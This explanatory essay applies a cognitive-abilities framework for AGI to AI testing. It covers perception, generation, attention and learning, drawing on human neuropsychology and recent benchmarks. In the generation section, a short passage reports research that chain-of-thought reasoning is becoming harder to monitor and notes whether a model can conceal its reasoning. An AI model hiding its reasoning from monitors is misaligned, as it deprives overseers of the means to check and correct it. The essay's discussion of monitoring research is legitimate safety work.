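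These scores went out of date within months. Qwen reports that Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model from August 2026, scored 65.7% on *BabyVision*, up from 28.9% for Qwen3.6-27B. With "CI", presumably a code interpreter that can crop and measure images, it reached 85.6%. People would need the same tool for a fair comparison with that score. The questions are public, and Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 more examples for training, so some of the improvement may come from practice on very similar puzzles.

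On other tests, current models range from well below people to level with them. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes 522 questions about what an image or video implies, such as which way the wind is blowing in a photograph of a flag. People got 93.1% right and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, the task is to draw a floor plan of a flat based on about 20 photographs. Gemini 4 Carbon tied with the human score of 0.586, on a scale where random plans score 0 and perfect ones 1. The task also requires planning and drawing, so it is a less direct measure of perception.

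A test without human scores, such as Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), can compare models but can't place them on the framework's scale. Gemini 4 Carbon, which had tools for inspecting the images, got the highest score on this test, answering 103 of 161 questions about scientific images correctly on all three attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored about the same as each other although Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often, so using tools more often does not always help.

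### Whether recognition depends on simpler skills

The split into low and high levels suggests that a system first detects edges and shapes, then uses them to recognise things. LG's training fits this pattern, but human development may be less orderly. Science 2.0's *At 2 Months, Babies Can Categorize Objects* (2026) reports evidence that babies may sort objects into categories while their eyesight is still poor.

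The models of 2024 recognised objects but failed at simple judgements. A patient known as AA showed roughly the reverse pattern. She had optic aphasia, a difficulty in naming things by sight, but *Clinical and structural disconnectome evaluation in a case of optic aphasia* reports that she matched length, size and orientation within the normal range. Together the two cases resemble a double dissociation, but an argument from double dissociation normally compares two patients whose brains had much the same layout before the damage, and the models never had that layout.

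It is also possible that the models see lines and angles well enough but can't report them. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* cites research on open models in which the part that processes images had captured enough information about such properties, but the part that produces text made poor use of it. Something similar happens in a woman known as DF, who has had apperceptive agnosia since carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988. She can't report the angle of a slot but turns her hand correctly to post a card through it. If the models are like DF in this respect, they may well use edges and angles to recognize objects, and the tests show only that they answer questions about edges and angles badly.

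Chen and colleagues favour a related explanation, that models translate a picture into words too early and so lose the exact curve of a contour. In one of their examples, Gemini described the path of a line in words, switched to a different line at a crossing and put the rubbish in the wrong bins. They then tried models that answer by drawing on the image, which should avoid the problem. The best answered 18.3% of a similar set of questions correctly and solved none of the mazes. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the models, questions and marking differed, but they give the explanation little support.

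Testers can still use the human list to decide what to check in AI systems, as long as they don't treat success at one level as evidence of success at the other. That inference is usually safe for people, because someone who can recognise a bicycle in a photograph can almost always tell which of two lines is longer. The framework's single score for perception relies on the same pattern. If testers averaged the results of a system at the 95th percentile for naming objects and the 5th for comparing lines, the system would score at the 50th, the same as a person who is average at both.

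## Generation of text, speech, actions and thoughts

Generation is the ability to produce output. Burnell and colleagues describe four kinds. Text covers both natural language and computer code. Audio is mostly speech, which testers would judge on pronunciation, rhythm and emotional expression as well as on grammar and word choice. Actions include moving a body or a robot, operating a computer with key presses and mouse movements, and using tools. The fourth kind is thought, which stays inside the system. The researchers leave out image generation because they regard it as something AI systems can do and people can't.

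People and machines produce text differently, just as they perceive it differently. A language model outputs text directly, while a person has to write or type it. If people had only a few minutes to write an essay, their scores would partly reflect their typing speed, so testers would need to give them plenty of time.

### Knowing what to say and being unable to say it

In the framework, generation covers only producing an output, while planning which action to take belongs to executive functions. Burnell and colleagues claim that producing a good output can be "at least partly decoupled" from deciding what to produce. They cite no research for this, but since the nineteenth century neurologists have described patients who fit the claim.

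In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined Louis Victor Leborgne, who had aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Leborgne could say little except "tan". When Broca asked how many years he had been in the hospital, Leborgne opened his hand four times and then held up one finger to give the correct answer, 21. He gave the same answer the next day. Broca thought that Leborgne's intelligence had suffered too, but not nearly enough to explain why he couldn't speak.

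The German neurologist Hugo Liepmann described a similar problem with movement in 1900. His patient, a 48-year-old government official, had apraxia, which meant he had trouble making purposeful movements although he wasn't paralysed. Other doctors had thought he had dementia. When Liepmann asked him to make a gesture or pick out an object, he usually did the wrong thing with his right hand, but he did much better with his left when Liepmann held the right hand still. He must have understood the requests, so the fault lay somewhere between knowing what to do and getting his right hand to do it. This is only one patient, but the comparison is a good one because he responded to the same requests with each hand.

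The boundary between choosing what to say and producing it is less clear. In his 1989 book *Speaking*, the psychologist Willem Levelt divided speech into deciding on a message, putting it into words and pronouncing the words. Burnell and colleagues count the second step as generation, since their sub-abilities include grammar and choosing apt words. Picking a slightly wrong word is therefore a generation problem, while deciding to make the wrong point is a problem with another ability. In a long answer, testers will often find it hard to tell which happened.

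### Code and language in the brain

For code generation, Burnell and colleagues cite *The Language of Programming*, a 2019 article by Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues. It points out parallels between programming and natural language and suggests that the brain might process both with some of the same mechanisms, though it isn't an imaging study.

Fedorenko's group then tested the idea, and the results mostly contradicted it. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) scanned people's brains while they read short programs and while they read sentences describing similar problems. Some programs were in Python and others in ScratchJr, a picture-based programming language for children. The brain's language regions responded strongly to the sentences but weakly or not at all to the code. The code activated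 a network that people also use for logic, mathematics and many other demanding tasks.

A group at Johns Hopkins University reached much the same conclusion in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* (2020). The group analysed scans of 15 programmers, all with at least five years' experience. Reading code activated a network distinct from the language network. This network overlapped with the one for formal logic and, to a lesser degree, the one for mathematics.

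Both groups studied reading, which the framework covers under perception. *Neurological Divide* (2020) is more relevant to writing. Ryan Krueger and colleagues had people type code and prose on a special keyboard inside a scanner. Prose activated language regions on the left side of the brain, while code involved more activity on the right, including in regions associated with attention, working memory and planning.

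The imaging evidence therefore counts against treating code as a kind of language. The framework can still group code with text, since Burnell and colleagues sort outputs by their form. But the grouping complicates scoring, because an average of prose and code scores would combine two skills that seem to depend on different parts of the brain. The code score could also overlap heavily with reasoning and executive functions. The definition limits this overlap by requiring only that code be structurally and syntactically correct, so a program that runs but calculates the wrong thing would presumably pass.

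### An expense claim, step by step

Researchers often test action by giving an AI agent control of a computer and a task to complete on its own. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 such tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim back travel costs through a company's outdated website.

The agent starts with a guide to the website open on the screen, and reads it to find the account codes and the rules about attachments. It looks for receipts and e-tickets in an email inbox and for the matching charges on a bank's website. The receipts are messy, so it has to work out which figure to claim. The claim also needs employee details that aren't in the instructions, and the agent has to dig them out of an earlier report. While it is working, a new email arrives that changes what it should do. Some of the evidence is also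 inconsistent, and the agent should ask the user about this before it checks the claim and submits it. (Another AI model plays the user.)

A grading program then compares the final state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. The agent earns partial credit for the checkpoints it passes. A stricter score counts only the tasks it completes in full. An agent that enters the wrong amount on a claim may still earn most of the partial credit, even though an accounts department would reject the claim.

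The gap between the two scores is large. The table combines XLANG Lab's results from June 2026 with later ones from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and from Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard.

| System | Partial credit | Completed in full | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | All 108 tasks, run by XLANG Lab |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | Only tasks that work offline |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | Run by Simular, which helped to create the benchmark |
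| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Modified tasks and grading |

The last three systems were tested under different conditions, so ranking them is risky, but all three scored well above the best result from June. None of these scores can be converted to percentiles, because XLANG Lab had only two people complete each task, to check that it worked.

The previous version of the test, which has much shorter tasks, does have a human score. By August 2026 the top agent had completed 90.2% of these tasks, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), while gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8* gives a human score of 72.4%. That human score comes from the original 2024 test, and its developers have since fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks, so people might well do better on the corrected version.

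### Separating execution from planning

XLANG Lab examined the runs and found that the agents usually failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked the user, or submitted work without checking it. In the framework, most of these are failures of memory, attention, metacognition and executive functions. The agents rarely failed because they couldn't operate the interface or write code, so a low score on OSWorld 2.0 is weak evidence of poor generation.

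Lower success on longer tasks also seems to suggest poor planning, but clumsy execution could produce a similar decline. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. If an agent had a 1 in 200 chance of an unnoticed mouse slip at each step, it would get through 300 steps without a slip only 22% of the time (0.995^300). The two explanations can't be distinguished by success rates alone, which is why examining individual runs matters.

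Agents can also avoid the mouse and keyboard. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on writing code, working with files and sending commands directly to other software. Claude Opus 4.7 spent 37% of its effort on these methods and 37% on the visible interface. This is fine when testing whether a system can file an expense claim, but it is a problem when measuring the sub-ability of computer control, which Burnell and colleagues define by key presses and mouse movements.

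Testers can isolate execution by choosing what the system should say or do and asking it only to carry that out. Clinicians do this when they ask a patient to repeat a sentence or copy a gesture. On computers, the nearest equivalent is ScreenSpot-Pro, which TechRadar describes as a test of whether a model understands where to interact with an interface. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on it, up from 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

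However, even this test mainly measures whether the model can find the button, which is perception rather than execution. A person who has found the right button can still miss it if their hand slips, but a model only has to name a position on the screen, and the computer puts the pointer there. There may therefore be very little left to score once testers remove planning and perception from computer control.

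### Robots and cars

Robots leave more for a test of generation to measure, because a gripper can drop a cup even when the robot has seen it and chosen the right movement. AGI Society points to Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 project that pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot, as a benchmark for robot autonomy. Comparing such robots with people is difficult because people using their own hands have fingers and a sense of touch that the robot may lack, while people steering the robot remotely have to cope with the controls. The framework's rule that people and robots should work under the same conditions doesn't settle which comparison is right.

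Driving avoids this difficulty because people and computers control much the same machine. AGI Society also lists safety research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Some of that research compares the crash rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers.

Crash rates are a good measure of whether a car drives safely, but they depend on how well it sees hazards and decides what to do about them, as well as how well it steers and brakes. A car that steers perfectly can still drive into a road closed for construction because it failed to see the closure or chose the wrong response. To isolate execution better, a test could give the system a marked line and a speed to follow, and measure how far the car strays from them.

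### Thoughts as an output

Burnell and colleagues define thought generation as producing internal thoughts that can guide decisions, whether in words, images or a more abstract form. They concede that thoughts "may be difficult or impossible to evaluate", but include thought generation because conscious thought is critical to human problem solving and there is substantial evidence that it helps AI systems too.

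That is a good reason to care about thoughts, but a weaker reason to score them separately. If thinking helps a system solve problems, its problem-solving score should already reflect the benefit. The framework's principle of judging what a system does, not how it does it, also suggests that two systems with equally good answers should get equal marks, even if only one produced thoughts.

"Impossible" may also be too pessimistic, since psychologists have found indirect ways to study thoughts. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed eight people pairs of drawings and asked whether both showed the same three-dimensional object. The time people needed rose steadily with the angle between the two views, by about a second for every 60 degrees, as if they were turning one object in their minds. Testers can compare an AI system's accuracy with and without reasoning before it answers,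 which shows how much the thoughts help but not what they contain.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Grading this text may not be the same as grading the model's thoughts, since people can think about at least some things without language. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men whose aphasia had severely damaged their grammar, and all three could still solve arithmetic problems with brackets.

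Models can also work things out without writing them down. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues conclude that written reasoning will probably become less useful for monitoring what models are doing as they become more intelligent. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

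OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, partly because Astra needs fewer written steps, but Astra still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require. Testers who grade written reasoning would therefore probably learn more from hard problems than from easy ones, where a model that writes almost nothing may have reasoned badly or may not have needed to write its reasoning down.

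## Attention

Burnell and colleagues use "attention" as psychologists do, to mean concentrating on some things at the expense of others, as when someone follows one conversation in a noisy room. AI engineers usually use the word for a calculation inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

Attention in the engineering sense is computed by a transformer's attention heads. For each token, a head scores how relevant the earlier tokens are, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to mix information from those tokens. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) measures how widely a head spreads its weight, from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (the same on every token). Because heads specialise, the study looks only at the few that attend most to the letters in its task. This spread does not measure attention in the framework's sense, because a model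 can still answer wrongly when a head puts most of its weight on the right token.

The framework divides attention into three parts. Capacity is how much a system can focus on at once. Selective attention is the ability to stay focused on what matters for the current goal, ignore distractions and shift focus when necessary. Stimulus-driven attention is the tendency for new or changed things to draw focus.

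Ignoring distractions can conflict with noticing unexpected events that matter. A driver should ignore billboards but notice a child stepping into the road. Burnell and colleagues describe a "delicate balance" between the two demands. Testers need to check both, because a system that disregarded everything outside its instructions would do very well on a test of distraction but miss important events.

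### What people fail to notice or ignore

In 1935 the American psychologist John Ridley Stroop asked 100 students to name the colours of 100 patches, which took them 63 seconds on average. Naming the ink colours of words for other colours, such as "red" printed in blue, took them 110 seconds. The students knew that the words were irrelevant but couldn't ignore them. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), half a century of replications have confirmed the effect, but children who can't yet read show little of it.

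The Stroop task measures more than attention. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (2025) notes that researchers also use it to measure processing speed, flexibility and executive function. Someone may focus well on the ink color and still struggle to suppress the habit of reading the word, and the framework counts that suppression as an executive function.

In the flanker task, the distraction comes from neighbouring symbols. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) describes a version in which people see a string of letters and respond only to the middle one, pressing one key for X or C and another for B or V. "XXCXX" is easy because every letter is assigned to the same key, while "BBCBB" is harder because the neighbouring letters are assigned to the wrong key.

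People can also miss things they would have wanted to notice. In 1999 Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris showed 192 people a 75-second film of two teams passing basketballs, and asked them to count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked across the scene for about five seconds. About 46% of the viewers failed to notice, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. What viewers were looking for affected what they noticed. The gorilla was black, and 58% of those counting the black team's passes noticed it, compared with 27% of those counting the white team's.

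Brain damage provides the best evidence that attention is separate from perception. After a stroke, usually on the right side of the brain, some people ignore the left side of the world, a condition called spatial neglect. In 1978 Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti asked two such patients in Milan to imagine standing in the cathedral square and describe it. The patients mostly left out the buildings on their left when they imagined facing the cathedral. When they imagined facing the other way, they named many of those buildings and left out the ones they had just described.

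Poor eyesight can't explain this, because the patients weren't looking at the square. They hadn't forgotten the buildings either. People with the opposite problem are blind in half of their visual field, but they know it and turn their heads to compensate. The two conditions form a double dissociation between seeing and attending. However, they concern attention to places, which differs considerably from finding the relevant sentence in a long contract.

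### A source that rejects the usual division

For stimulus-driven attention, Burnell and colleagues cite "Top-down versus bottom-up attentional control: a failed theoretical dichotomy", a 2012 article by Edward Awh, Artem Belopolsky and Jan Theeuwes. The citation is awkward because the framework describes selective attention as "top-down" and stimulus-driven attention as "bottom-up".

In the traditional account, attention goes either to what fits a person's goals (top-down) or to what stands out physically, like a flash of light (bottom-up). Awh and colleagues argue that a person's history also matters. People find a target faster if it has the same colour as the previous one. A colour that earned them money in one task can also distract them in a later one, even when it no longer earns anything and doesn't stand out. Neither goals nor physical salience explains this. Awh and colleagues propose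 that goals, history and physical salience combine in a single map of what deserves attention.

They don't deny that a sudden flash draws attention, which is roughly what the framework cites them for, but they argue that two categories leave something out. The Stroop effect seems a good example, because the words distract people who have learned to read, even though reading isn't the goal and the words needn't be especially conspicuous.

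The framework's division still works as a list of things to test, but it is less useful for explaining a low score. Testers can check whether a system ignores distractions and notices changes even if they don't know what causes its mistakes. One system might be distracted by large bold type and another by a phrase that was common in its training data, and both would score badly on ignoring distractions. Further tests could separate these causes. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tests models on images of coloured words and varies the size, weight and contrast of the lettering, which changes how much a word stands out. It also uses made-up words, which a model can't have learned to associate with a colour.

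### A worked test for a language model

Suppose a system has to say who can open the boathouse after reading "Priya has the blue key. The blue key opens the boathouse." Testers would first give it these two sentences alone, since a failure here would have a cause other than distraction. They would then add filler, such as a description of the lake, which only makes the input longer, and distractors, such as "Tom has the green key, which opened the boathouse until May", which suggest a wrong answer.

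The scores below are made up for this example, and imagine a system that gets 99% of such questions right with no added text.

| Added text | Short input | Long input |
|---|---|---|
| Filler only | 98% | 94% |
| Filler and distractors | 88% | 66% |

Extra length alone lowers the score by 4 percentage points, and distractors alone lower it by 10. If the two effects added up, the system would score 84% on long inputs with distractors. It scores 66%, so distractors lower the score more in longer inputs. Testers would also vary the position of the relevant sentences, in case the system reads the beginning of a document better than the middle.

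In this example, the question and the relevant sentence both contain the word "boathouse", so a system could find the sentence by matching words. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, avoids such overlaps. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99.3% of NoLiMa's questions correctly on short inputs but only 69.7% on inputs of 32,000 tokens. At that length, most of the other models tested scored less than half of what they did on short inputs. These models are now old, so the results are better evidence that the test works than of what current systems can do.

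Short distractions can also cause errors. In another 2025 study, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to maths problems. One sentence, about how much cats sleep, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. But the researchers had searched for sentences that caused errors, so a typical irrelevant remark would probably do less harm.

One entry in the Kaggle competition's attention track used live news stories too recent to have been in a model's training data as distractors. Of 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score, 0.72 out of 1, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. The zero is suspicious for such a capable model, which may have been badly distracted or may have failed to give its answers in the format the scoring required. Running the same tasks without the news stories would help show which happened.

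Tests of stimulus-driven attention need something unexpected that the system *should* respond to, such as the email that arrives partway through the expense-claim task in OSWorld 2.0. A simpler test could give a system a long report, have it count the dates, and check whether it also mentions an urgent safety warning on one of the pages. The instructions couldn't mention the warning, because noticing it would then be part of the goal.

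Human scores are hard to collect for very long inputs. A text of 32,000 tokens is about 24,000 English words, which takes more than an hour and a half to read at 250 words a minute. A million tokens would take about 50 hours. Letting people search the text would save time, but their scores would then partly measure how well they search, as with the memory test.

### Stroop and flanker tests on models

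Classic laboratory tasks are much shorter, and psychologists already have plenty of human data for them. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 such tasks to 54 models with downloadable weights. In their Stroop task, a written label replaced the ink colour, and the model had to report the label and ignore the word.

The models answered 92.6% of questions correctly when the word and the label agreed, but only 55.5% when they conflicted. Among about 520 people who had done the original task, accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. When the models were wrong, they had usually answered with the word itself. The nine largest models were much closer to people. Conflict lowered their accuracy by about 4 percentage points more than it lowered people's, and the uncertainty was large enough that there might be no difference.

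On the flanker test, only 18 of the 54 models did reliably better than guessing even when the neighbours matched the middle symbol. Among those 18, conflicting neighbours raised the error rate by 32 percentage points more than they did in people. Across all 54 models, the increase was only slightly larger than in people, but this doesn't show good attention, because a model that guesses throughout can't get much worse when the neighbours conflict.

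In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, the models handled matching strings almost perfectly but got only 40% to 60% of the conflicting ones right, about what they would get by guessing between the two possible responses. Models that always followed the neighbours would have scored close to zero, so these models seem to have followed the middle letter some of the time.

Neither comparison is as fair as the framework requires. Hou and colleagues didn't give the text versions to people, and the people they compared the models with had to respond quickly, while the models had no time limit. Much of the human Stroop effect is slower responses, as in Stroop's original experiment, and an untimed test can't detect that. Replacing ink color with a written label also changes the task, because the model has to choose between two written words. Hou and colleagues didn't test closed models, so their results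 don't cover the leading commercial systems.

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) uses a kind of conflict that suits text better. Its prompts give familiar words new meanings, sometimes the opposite of the usual ones. All 11 versions of small open models tested showed interference from the old meanings. Interference was stronger when the prompt presented the new meaning as a rule of a game than as part of a technical document. The models had learned the old meanings in training, so the interference looks like the effect of history that Awh and colleagues described.

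### Whether a model has limited resources

Burnell and colleagues consider attention critical for systems with "limited cognitive resources". People clearly fit that description. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimates that they can focus on only about four items at once. The description less obviously fits Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that accepts a million tokens.

One reason to think it does is that a head's weights have to add up to one. Suppose a head scores the relevant token 5 points higher than each of *n* irrelevant tokens. In the standard formula, the relevant token's share of the weight is

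e⁵ / (e⁵ + n).

The relevant token gets 60% of the attention weight when there are 100 irrelevant tokens, but only 1.5% when there are 10,000. To keep its share when the number of irrelevant tokens grows tenfold, its lead in score must grow by about 2.3 points. Attention weight is therefore literally scarce. Some models also don't use every token at every layer. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), Kimi K3 has only 24 layers of full attention. The other 69 use a method that needs less compute because it compresses earlier text into a fixed-size summary.

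*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. The models saw a series of letters and had to say whether each matched the one a set number of steps back. They made more mistakes as the number of steps grew, as people do. Sharpening the attention heads' focus made almost no difference, though it should have helped if the heads were spreading their weight too thinly. On most of the matches that the models missed, the relevant heads had attended to the right letter. Suppressing the identity of the other letters did help, which suggests that the models found the right letter and then mixed it up with its neighbours.

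That experiment used short inputs, where attention is less likely to be spread too thin. But a 2025 study by Yufeng Du and colleagues supports a similar conclusion for long inputs. Longer inputs made models worse at maths, coding and answering questions even when the models could retrieve every relevant fact. The decline remained when the researchers blocked the models from attending to the irrelevant text. Since that text could no longer take any of the heads' weight, a shortage of weight can't have been the whole problem.

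The framework can score attention without settling this because it measures what a system does. A model that answers worse when distractors are present counts as having an attention problem, whether its heads missed the right sentence or found it and garbled it. The drops in accuracy are therefore a better reason to test attention in AI systems than the premise that their resources are limited. That premise may not fully explain human failures either. Gong notes that the results fit a long-standing theory of human working memory, in which people forget because items interfere with one another.

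## Learning

Burnell and colleagues define learning as acquiring knowledge or skills, and they treat keeping them as part of memory. They list six kinds of learning that an AGI should be able to use.

| Kind | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept formation | Picking out the features that things share | Grasping what makes a game a game |
| Associative learning | Linking things that occur together | Expecting rain when the sky darkens |
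| Reinforcement learning | Learning from rewards and punishments | Avoiding a café after a bad meal |
| Observational learning | Learning by watching others | Copying how a colleague ties a knot |
| Procedural learning | Learning a skill by practising it | Riding a bicycle |
| Language learning | Learning words and grammar, including those of programming languages | Picking up Italian |

These kinds of learning overlap because some are defined by where the information comes from and others by what the learner acquires. For example, a toddler who repeats a word because it made the adults laugh is doing both reinforcement learning and language learning.

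### Improving without remembering the lessons

For procedural learning, Burnell and colleagues cite Cohen and Squire's 1980 study of mirror reading. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* (Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues, 2015) describes the study in detail. It included six people without amnesia and eight with it, four of whom had Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that results from a lack of vitamin B1, usually because of alcoholism. Participants read aloud three nouns in mirror writing from each card and pressed a button when they finished. They practised on three consecutive days and came back 13 weeks later.

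Half of the cards were repeated and the other half were always new. People could get faster on new cards only by getting better at mirror reading, but on repeated cards, remembering the words also helped. The patients got faster on both, though they gained less from the repetition than the other participants did. They had trouble recognising the words afterwards, but they still had the skill after 13 weeks.

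Oudman and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about how fast the patients learned. In their table, they list the same rate as for healthy people, but in the text they write that patients in studies of this kind needed extra sessions. With only eight patients, a small difference would be hard to detect.

A 1984 study by Martone and colleagues completed a double dissociation. Eight people with Korsakoff's syndrome learned mirror reading at a normal rate but didn't recognise the words. Ten people with Huntington's disease, which damages the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, recognised the words but didn't learn the skill at a normal rate.

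The separation has limits, though. The amnesic patient HM learned to trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, and *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* (Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues, 1993) found that he kept the skill for a year. But *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that HM received spoken instructions every time, so he had the facts he needed while practising, even though he lost them later. Patients with amnesia also failed to improve normally on a five-disc version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, although one patient did learn a three-disc version.

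These studies distinguish learning a skill from learning a fact, as Burnell and colleagues do in a footnote. Their definition of learning includes learning through instruction, but none of their six kinds of learning is simply learning a fact by being told it.

### How babies find words

Speech has no reliable pauses between words, so a baby has to work out where each word starts and ends. In *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) tested whether babies can do this by learning which syllables tend to follow which. They played the babies two minutes of synthetic speech made of four nonsense words in random order, without pauses or changes of stress. Part of it went "bidakupadotigolabubidaku".

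The useful clue is the transitional probability from one syllable to the next:

probability that Y follows X = (number of times XY occurs) / (number of times X occurs).

The stream contained 180 words, or about 45 repetitions of each. "Da" always follows "bi", so the probability of "da" after "bi" is 1. "Ku" ends a word, and any of the other three words can come next, so "pa" follows it about 15 times out of 45, a probability of 0.33. The drop from 1 to 0.33 marks the end of a word.

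The researchers then played single strings and measured how long each baby kept looking towards the sound. The harder of two experiments tested 24 babies. Some strings were words from the stream, and others were "part-words", which joined the end of one word to the beginning of another. The babies listened to the part-words for 7.6 seconds on average and to the words for 6.8, presumably because the part-words seemed newer.

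The babies had heard each part-word only about a third as often as each word, so they might have been responding to how often they had heard the whole string. A follow-up study, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, concluded that babies do use transitional probabilities.

In *Statistical learning*, Aslin (2017) stresses that the babies had no instruction, reward or feedback. This is a good reason to separate associative learning from reinforcement learning, but a weaker one for separating it from language learning, since the babies were doing both. Researchers have since found the same kind of learning with other senses and in other species, so part of language learning may be a general ability applied to speech.

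### Weights, context and notes

An AI system can learn in three main ways. The first is training, in which developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The second is in-context learning, in which the model uses information in its current input without changing its weights. The third is writing to an external store, such as a file of notes that the harness can put back into the context later.

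*Continual Learning Exam (2026)*, a test of whether AI agents improve with experience, describes all three with one formula:

(new θ, new s) = U(θ, s, e).

Here θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the harness stores outside them (including the current context and saved notes), e for the new experience, and U for the procedure that updates θ and s. If the weights are fixed, only s can change.

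Suppose someone tells an AI office assistant that the weekly deadline has moved from Friday to Thursday. A system that learns only in context will use the new deadline until the conversation ends. One that also saves a note can use it the following week, if it retrieves the note. Retraining would build the new deadline into the model's weights, but doing this for every such fact would be laborious and could damage what the model learned earlier. Research in 1989 showed that training a neural network on new material could overwrite the old, a problem now called catastrophic forgetting.

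Burnell and colleagues observe in a footnote that many current systems learn only during training or in context. They think robust systems should keep acquiring knowledge and skills and retain them. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex do some of this by saving notes and reusable procedures. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, the developers decide how this storage works, but the agent can choose some of what it keeps.

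Written notes may preserve facts better than skills. One man with Korsakoff's syndrome learned a method for squaring two-digit numbers and applied it as fast as healthy people, but couldn't say what it was. If an AI system learns something from practice that is equally hard to put into words, written notes won't capture it. Saving a working program helps with some skills, but probably not with those that depend on judgement.

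### A lesson in an invented language

To test learning, testers need something the system can't already know. Suppose they teach it three sentences of a made-up language.

| Sentence | Meaning |
|---|---|
| teko luran | The dog slept, and I saw it |
| teko luros | The dog slept, and someone told me |
| mipa daran | The child sang, and I saw it |

The system then has to translate "The child slept, and someone told me". The answer, "mipa luros", is not in the lesson, so the system has to work out that the ending "-an" marks something the speaker saw and "-os" something the speaker heard about. As with Cohen and Squire's new cards, remembering the earlier examples isn't enough to handle the new sentence.

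As a control, the testers ask the same questions without the lesson. Suppose each question has four possible answers, and the system gets 25% right without the lesson, as it would by guessing, and 85% with it. It has gained 60 points out of a possible 75, or 80%:

gain = (score with lesson − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) uses the same formula to measure learning from experience. Education researchers had earlier used it to compare ways of teaching physics.

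A system could also fail because it reasons badly. Testers could check this with a second version of the test that gives the meaning of every word and ending. If the system still can't build the sentence, its problem isn't learning the language from examples.

### Learning from a manual

A month before Burnell and Kelly made learning one of the competition's tracks, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published *CL-bench*, a test of how well models learn from written material. Its 1,899 tasks are based on material that experts either invented, such as the laws of a fictional country and a new programming language, or took from altered or obscure sources. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so very few answers came from training.

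Even with the material, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved only 23.7% of the tasks. In one task, the models had a manual for controlling delivery drones, and a user demanded that they deliver hazardous goods urgently, using a command that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused because the manual listed no such command. But its alternative left out the required airspace request, which was in the manual.

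The marking was strict because a model had to meet every criterion to solve a task, and tasks had 16.6 criteria on average. If a model had a 92% chance of meeting each criterion and its errors were independent, it would solve only about 25% of tasks (0.92^16.6). More than a third of GPT-5.1's failures involved the wrong format, which is weak evidence about whether it learned the content. Still, over half involved ignoring something in the material.

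Models had more trouble when they had to discover a rule themselves. GPT-5.1 solved about 24% to 25% of tasks in which the material set out the relevant knowledge, rules or procedures, but 18.1% of tasks that required it to find patterns in data or work out how a simulated world behaved. Tasks of the second kind are closer to concept formation.

In July, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification (2026)* tried twelve methods of helping models with this test and found that they did little better than giving the model all the material. The study also traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the material or the task, where most of them were stated outright, so the models were failing to use information they already had.

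These scores are for models from late 2025. Newer models probably do better, but OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.2, did worse than GPT-5.1, at 18.1%.

A human baseline looks feasible because the average input, at about 10,400 tokens, takes roughly half an hour to read, and the longest takes a little over three hours.

### Learning by trial

Asawa and colleagues tested whether systems improve with practice. In one of their six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables and columns have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory searches per question and gets a higher score for using fewer. It should need fewer searches once it has learned the layout, but the database changes halfway through the questions, and some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

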